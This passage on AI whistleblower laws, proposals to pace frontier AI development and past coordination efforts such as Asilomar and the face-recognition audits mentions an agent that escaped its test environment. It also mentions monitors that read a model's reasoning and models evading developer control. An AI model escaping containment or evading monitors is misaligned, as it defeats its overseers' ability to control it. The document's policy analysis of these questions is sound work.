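Companies and governments have since met some of the requests. OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms. California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and the European Union accepts anonymous reports from outside the company, though neither has set up the independent expert organisation requested. Whether employees can criticise openly still depends on the employer. Anthropic tolerated criticism when Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly endorsed much of Coxon's warning, but had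 made no binding commitment to do so. No American law grants the last request. EU law comes closer, because it can protect people who go public about a breach of the law after official channels have failed.

### Why ordinary law misses lawful dangers

The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity". *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that no general federal statute protects American private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives nuclear energy as another example.

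Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, whose general whistleblower law is fairly strong. It bars employers from punishing people who report a violation of any law to the government or within the company, so the tester would need a violation to report. A court might decide that misrepresenting the test results was illegal, but Bullock and Arnold consider that highly uncertain, and releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. They compare the situation to the early years of online file-sharing. Napster, the best-known service, began in 1999, and in 2005 American courts were still settling what its successors could lawfully do.

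Trade-secret law leaves the same gap. Since 2016 a federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A tester who discloses a lawful danger could lose the job and also be sued for revealing the test results.

Some American laws already protect people who report dangers even when nobody has broken a rule. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, Illinois uses similar wording for all employees, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. These laws show that courts can apply such a standard, though courts have more experience with unsafe track than with the results of AI model evaluations.

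### California, the European Union and Congress

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on companies that train frontier models, includes a chapter on whistleblowers. In the European Union, reports of breaches of the AI Act now fall under an older directive that protects whistleblowers in many industries. In the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is only a bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with two other Republican senators and three Democrats.

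| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a professional connection to the provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
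| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague able to act | The European AI Office, national authorities or the employer | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague able to act |
| Remedy | Court orders before trial, legal fees, and remedies under other laws | Protection from retaliation through national law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |
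| Status | In force since January 2026 | AI Office channel open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since 2 August 2026 | Not law; in a Senate committee as of July 2026 |

California's law protects few people and covers few dangers. To count as a catastrophic risk, a danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a chemical or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. LawAI criticised an earlier draft because it would not protect someone who reported that a model gave excellent advice on conventional bombs. The final law still doesn't list conventional explosives.

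Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Coxon would probably not have been a covered employee in California, because the job was training models, not assessing their risks. Staff outside the safety roles can still use the state's older statute to report a breach of SB 53. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the new danger provision would offer little protection to an engineer worried about a lawful military use.

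SB 53 gives strong protection to the people it does cover. Much like the SEC's rule, it bars companies from even adopting a contract that would prevent a protected report. A judge can order temporary relief before trial and must consider whether retaliation would frighten other employees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also welcomes the requirement that companies post workplace notices of employees' rights.

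The rules on proof matter most when the two sides disagree about motives. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right.

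In a case covered by SB 53, an employee first has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This makes it harder for a company to justify the punishment by citing a minor fault that it would normally ignore. But a concern about child safety in one product would rarely meet the law's catastrophic threshold, so the executive would probably have had to rely on other laws.

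European law protects whistleblowers only when they report a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A danger that is lawful in the United States may therefore be a breach in Europe. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure reporting channel run by the AI Office, the European Commission's centre for AI governance. Users can answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page.

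According to eucrim, a European criminal-law journal, the AI Office should confirm receipt within seven working days and say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should report back on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and protection from retaliation began the same day. It is less clear how far this would help an employee in San Francisco whose contract and bosses are American.

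### Gaps in the federal bill

Grassley's bill would cover dangers and people that California's law leaves out, because it sets no minimum number of deaths and protects every current or former employee and contractor. If the Labor Department did not decide a complaint within 180 days, the whistleblower could take it to a federal jury. No contract could waive these rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups in favour, but PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page shows no activity after the bill went to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

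The bill's supporters have found several weaknesses in it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". In Bullock and Arnold's example, the company responded with safeguards that its own staff thought were weak. The tester would have to prove both that the model was dangerous and that the response was inadequate. The company could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. Federal employees don't face this extra requirement.

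The bill also leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a company's models. They may discover that the company has published only its good results, and the company could retaliate by cutting off their access. Many cases can depend on whom a law covers. In 2002, Congress protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress closed that loophole in 2010.

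Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect people who report breaches of state AI laws. As written, it would not protect someone who reported only a breach of a state law such as SB 53. They want it to stop employers from threatening a foreign worker's visa, and to treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

Shares may give an employer the most power over its staff. Frontier AI companies pay employees partly in shares that can be hard to sell without the company's help, and Sayidali and colleagues are unsure whether a court would treat the loss of those shares as retaliation. They propose adding a sentence to the bill to say explicitly that it is. The bill would let a whistleblower defeat a silencing agreement in court, but they want to ban such agreements outright, as the SEC does, because employees who don't know that an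 agreement is unenforceable will still obey it.

The bill offers no reward either, and existing AI fines would be too low to fund a useful one. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent reward would be $300,000 at most, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Gitau and colleagues suggest fining companies that retaliate up to 1 percent of their worldwide revenue. If governments fined the violation a whistleblower reported at the same rate, a company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million, and even a 10 percent reward would be $5 million.

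### Company channels and their use so far

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, graded seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Unless a company publishes the full policy, job applicants can't check whether reports to its anonymous hotline go to the board or to the manager whose project is in question.

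SB 53 now requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, to send each one who reports a monthly update on the investigation, and to share the reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. Sharing the reports would make it harder for senior people to remain unaware of a warning. But a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the release it concerned, and some warnings leave very little time to act, as when engineers at Morton Thiokol had one evening to stop the Challenger launch.

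From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an anonymised annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, since it could mean that employees see few catastrophic risks, that companies fix problems internally or that nobody trusts the channel. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's whistleblower programme started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of it. The best-known warnings about AI companies have come through journalists, open letters and social media, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects warnings made in these ways.

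### The case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are expensive to produce but quick to copy. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Secrecy can also protect the public. An employee who published the exact prompts that make a model help with cyberattacks would give attackers instructions.

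The American laws and drafts address the commercial objection mainly by limiting who may receive a report. An employee can tell a government body or someone inside the company, but not a newspaper or a competitor. California exempts employee reports from its public records law, and its attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them to other agencies. These limits deal with most of the objection if the government keeps its files secure. They do not cover a case in which someone reports a serious and urgent danger through the official channel and is ignored. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure then, or when reporting would clearly be futile.

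The federal bill may not fully protect confidential reports either. It covers only a "lawful act" by the whistleblower, and the existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to suspected violations of law. If an employee gave a regulator secret test results about a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the employee had acted unlawfully and so lost the bill's protection. Congress could prevent that dispute by extending the immunity to any report the bill allows.

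Employers also worry about mistaken claims, since a tester may see one alarming result without knowing about a safeguard that another team has built. SB 53 and the federal bill protect employees who had reasonable grounds for their belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. A rule that protected only correct reports would silence most people, because few can be certain before an investigation. The words "substantial and specific" exclude vaguer fears. Bullock and Arnold concede that this wording will probably leave out warnings about highly speculative future harms, which would include much of what Coxon said.

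An honest mistake does much less damage in a confidential report than in a viral post, as long as the person who receives the report can recognise the mistake. The federal bill does not create an office with that expertise. LawAI recommends a designated body with experience handling sensitive technical information. Beri and Baker would add advisers who could help employees judge whether they have reasonable grounds before they report.

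## Asking for a common halt

A company that believes its own whistleblower may still release the model because it expects a competitor to release something similar. Scientists and AI employees have therefore sometimes asked a whole field to stop together. "We Will Not Be Divided" made this request of two companies over military uses. Other appeals have asked for a halt to an entire line of research.

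### Why each company waits for the others

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to slow down. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and A's ranking comes first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies would most like to slow down together, but a company that slows alone gets its worst outcome, because it loses customers and influence while the danger remains. For company A, the outcome is worth 4 if both slow, 3 if only B slows, 2 if both race, and 1 if only A slows. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. So A should slow only if p is above one half. Both companies can keep racing even though they want to slow down, because neither trusts the other to stop.

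Game theorists call it an assurance game when two companies would each stop if the other did, but neither is sure that the other would. A public statement can help solve it by making each company more confident that the other will stop. If both chief executives say openly that they would stop if the other did, each learns the other's preference and knows that the other has heard theirs.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape because a company does best by racing while its rival holds back. Changing the 3s in the table to 5s makes racing worth 2 + 3p, always one point more than slowing, so A would race even if it were certain that B would stop. A promise to stop does little when both companies gain by breaking it. Somebody has to catch and punish cheats, and a statement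 provides neither inspectors nor penalties. If inspectors catch only half the cheats, the penalty has to be more than two points to outweigh the one-point gain from racing.

The game the companies are playing depends on what their leaders believe. A chief executive who thinks a race could kill everyone, including the winner, probably has preferences like those in the table. One who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous does not have those preferences, but can still sign the same statement.

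### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Some of Joseph Rotblat's fellow atomic scientists tried to influence how the United States used the bomb. On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a report arguing that other countries could build a bomb within a few years. They wrote that only an international agreement could then prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. They proposed instead setting off the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from many countries.

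Franck took the report to Washington the next day for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Officials said Stimson was away, so Franck left it with Stimson's staff. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, added a note objecting that the report ignored the lives a quicker end to the war might save. On 1 June, Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. On 16 June its scientific panel, which included Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee kept to its recommendation. It is unclear whether Stimson ever read the report.

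Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped write it, then drew up a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July to send through official channels. Compton passed it on five days later, and it reached General Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to use the bomb. Groves held the petition until 1 August, when he sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Europe and never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

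Both appeals came after the main recommendation and had to pass through officials who disagreed with them. They were also secret, so neither the public nor any foreign government could respond. The scientists disagreed among themselves too. In a July poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory, 46 percent, the largest group, favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. The Franck group was right about the arms race, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, but no one knows whether a demonstration would have prevented that race.

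### Why the recombinant DNA halt held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

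About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They voted to let most recombinant DNA research resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the lab. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, the NIH published binding guidelines for the researchers it funded.

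Scientists appear to have kept to the halt almost everywhere. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and their staff mostly knew one another, so a violation would have been hard to hide. Many American laboratories depended on NIH money and had reason not to defy rules the agency was about to write. The full halt lasted only about seven months, so a laboratory that obeyed risked losing a discovery to a rival but did not risk having to close. Researchers could also see what would end the halt, because engineers could build sealed laboratories and biologists could test whether weakened bacteria survived.

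A small number of organisations lead AI development, but little else on that list applies to it. AI developers answer to different investors and governments, and a few months' delay can cost them billions of dollars. They also have nothing as easy to test as a weakened bacterium.

Critics objected that the scientists had settled the matter among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private by imposing and lifting the moratorium on their own. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. Residents near the laboratories had no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and asked Harvard to suspend its riskier experiments while a panel of citizens reviewed them.

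### The 2023 and 2025 letters

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk.

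No major developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later. The letter had copied Asilomar's short halt but not its means of enforcement. It did not explain how outsiders would tell, before a model was trained, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed. In May all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but did not ask them to do anything differently.

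In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in the AI Safety Newsletter. The newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories that month, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. By early 2026 the total had passed 130,000.

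Those numbers show broad support, but no chief executive of a leading company was on the list. In terms of the payoff table, each company could learn from the statement what much of the public wanted, but not what its rivals would do.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, staff at AI companies released a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

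The signers wanted the option to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). This helps explain why they gathered support so quickly. The list had 1,134 names on the first day, more than 1,200 on the second (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and more than 1,300 by 4 August (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the statement and went further, calling for mandatory rules.

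Many signers ran the companies whose pace was in question. They included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

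Little of this was dissent against a signer's own organisation. Amodei could already slow Anthropic down, and by signing he asked the government to reduce the downsides of doing so. An OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with a position the company had helped to write. Signing may have been riskier at Google or Meta, which did not endorse the statement that day. According to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Some may have feared reprisals, and others may have valued their privacy.

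Some of the personal comments came closer to dissent. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must slow it down. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

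A leader's signature is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation, because signing requires little sacrifice and may improve the company's reputation. It is more useful for coordination, because leaders decide whether to race. A rival company can learn almost nothing from a junior researcher's signature about what the signer's employer will do.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, defends asking for the tools early, arguing that companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. The American government would still have to build the tools, however, and get other countries to accept them. American companies and officials fear that a slowdown at home would let China take the lead.

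### An agreement among competitors

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

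Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They alleged that the leaders' exchange amounted to an agreement to slow development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

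They sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two airlines agree to run fewer flights, passengers pay more. The law generally treats agreements to limit output as harmful, whatever the reasons for them. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges.

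To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on four executives' public statements. Those statements could be read as separate opinions in favor of the same idea rather than promises to one another. But a vague statement gives rivals little assurance, while one definite enough to make them stop looks more like an illegal deal.

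Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American antitrust law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together. "Pacing the Frontier" was addressed to the government, so it was legally safer than the executives' exchange in September.

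The companies disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Both could be right, because the law leaves room for companies to publish safety data and admit inspectors, while a joint promise to delay new models is much riskier. An American waiver would not protect companies abroad, and the European Union no longer grants such exemptions on request.

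Critics of the waiver suspect that it would protect the companies more than the public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes ways to structure safety talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition encourages carelessness, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown could protect the leader's position, but it would also give rivals time to catch up unless the rules stopped them too. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lawyer, objected to "private self-serving agreements" over safety, much the same complaint Kennedy had made about Asilomar.

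### Capability limits

The companies had still not said at what point they would stop. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a way to measure that point. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the correct tokens, its log-perplexity is −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

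Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a score of around 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He published OpenAI's own scores, although this showed competitors where the company stood.

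*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluation organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI would have taken about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. That may be less time than companies would need to agree on a test.

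On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on the company's behalf in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve. They also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they proposed a series of conditional stops rather than a halt. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI had shown in September that a company can stop alone for a while, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its test environment. It said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

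Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. It measures only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index against GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to invent better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

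Log-perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. If two models each give the right word a probability of one quarter, the one that treats the word as a single token scores about 1.39, while one that splits it into two tokens with a probability of one half each scores about 0.69, although it predicts no better. Scoring each character would remove this difference, but the companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code.

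A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They still think the limit would be good, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it rests on a concrete number, but they prefer other ways of slowing down.

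One alternative is to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work this would cover. Companies would have an incentive to relabel capability research as safety or product work, so the definition errs towards covering too much. The simplest version would cover everything a company does, but that would also restrict the safety research that a slowdown is supposed to make time for.

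Any such limit would need inspectors with access to a company's records. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators working inside the company check such figures. Those checks would begin to provide the verification that a public statement lacks, but the evaluators could not punish a company that raced ahead.

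## Evidence, protest and national law

Advocates outside the AI companies have to persuade someone with authority over the companies or their customers, because they cannot resign in protest or stop a training run themselves. Some begin by measuring a danger that the seller has not measured, or has measured without publishing the results.

### Molina, Rowland and the ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realised that, for the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere would remove them. Over decades they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine atoms.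 Chlorine (Cl) attacks ozone (O₃), which shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before something else captures it.

The two chemists called for an end to CFC releases, although they had only a mechanism and production figures and no measurement of ozone loss. DuPont, the largest producer, answered that the theory was unproven, and promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a hazard to health. Like the engineers at Morton Thiokol, the critics had to prove the danger. For years new evidence seemed to weaken their case. As chemists revised the reaction rates, the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from 16.5 percent in 1979 to 2–4 percent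 in 1984.

American consumers had already begun to avoid aerosols when the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The ban was relatively easy because cheap substitutes existed, but CFC sales for refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. No model had predicted this loss, because none included the reactions on ice clouds that cause it.

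DuPont, which was well placed to sell replacements for CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on the chemicals in 1986. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. Governments later strengthened the treaty to require a full phase-out.

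Other researchers were close to Molina and Rowland's finding. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, though they were thinking about rocket exhaust. Somebody would probably have connected this to spray cans within a few years, but even that delay would have mattered because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Because of the 1974 paper, chemists already suspected CFCs and governments had already begun to negotiate when the ozone hole appeared.

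### "Gender Shades"

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research and later the central figure in the dispute at Google, published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Companies usually tested such programs on collections of mostly light-skinned faces, including one standard collection that was 86 percent light-skinned.

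Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They classified each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use for skin type, and grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Then they ran every portrait through the programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces each program got wrong.

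| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for roughly 70 percent of the mistakes Microsoft's program made. A customer who saw only the last column might have thought the program was fairly good for everybody.

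Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Megvii and 17 percent at IBM. At two companies that the first audit had not named, it was 31.4 percent (Amazon) and 22.5 percent (Kairos, a smaller firm). The comparison is good evidence that naming the first three companies made them fix the fault sooner, although it wasn't a controlled experiment.

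Amazon correctly objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police database, but error rates in matching also turned out to vary by race. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of them falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

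Some opponents of police surveillance objected instead that a more accurate program can do more harm. If an audit shows unequal error rates, the company can fix them, and a police force may then be more willing to buy the product.

### Police sales halts and city bans

The three American companies went further in June 2020, in the weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for racial profiling. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its product, Rekognition. Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell face recognition to American police until a national law governed it.

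The protests after Floyd's death clearly determined the timing, since two years had passed since the audit. The audits gave the companies a specific reason to cite and gave campaigners figures to use against them. Either the audits or the protests alone probably would not have been enough.

The halts did little to keep face recognition from the police. IBM and Microsoft had sold them little or none, and specialised suppliers such as Clearview AI, NEC and DataWorks Plus kept selling it. Detroit police had used DataWorks Plus software in the case of Robert Williams, whom they wrongly arrested in January 2020 after a false match.

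Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021. Its halt and Microsoft's both remain open-ended because Congress has not passed the law the companies said they wanted. Both halts are narrow. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. That year Microsoft tightened its rules, barring American police from using its OpenAI cloud service for face recognition. IBM, which had made the broadest promise, signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometrics system with face matching for the British government.

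In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using face recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 but reversed most of it in 2022, when city leaders were worried about violent crime. Virginia replaced a near-total ban with permissive rules the same year. In 2024, *The Washington Post* found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Boston and Portland, Oregon, kept their bans. A city can restrict its own police far more firmly than a supplier can, but its ban applies only within the city and a later council can repeal it.

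### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

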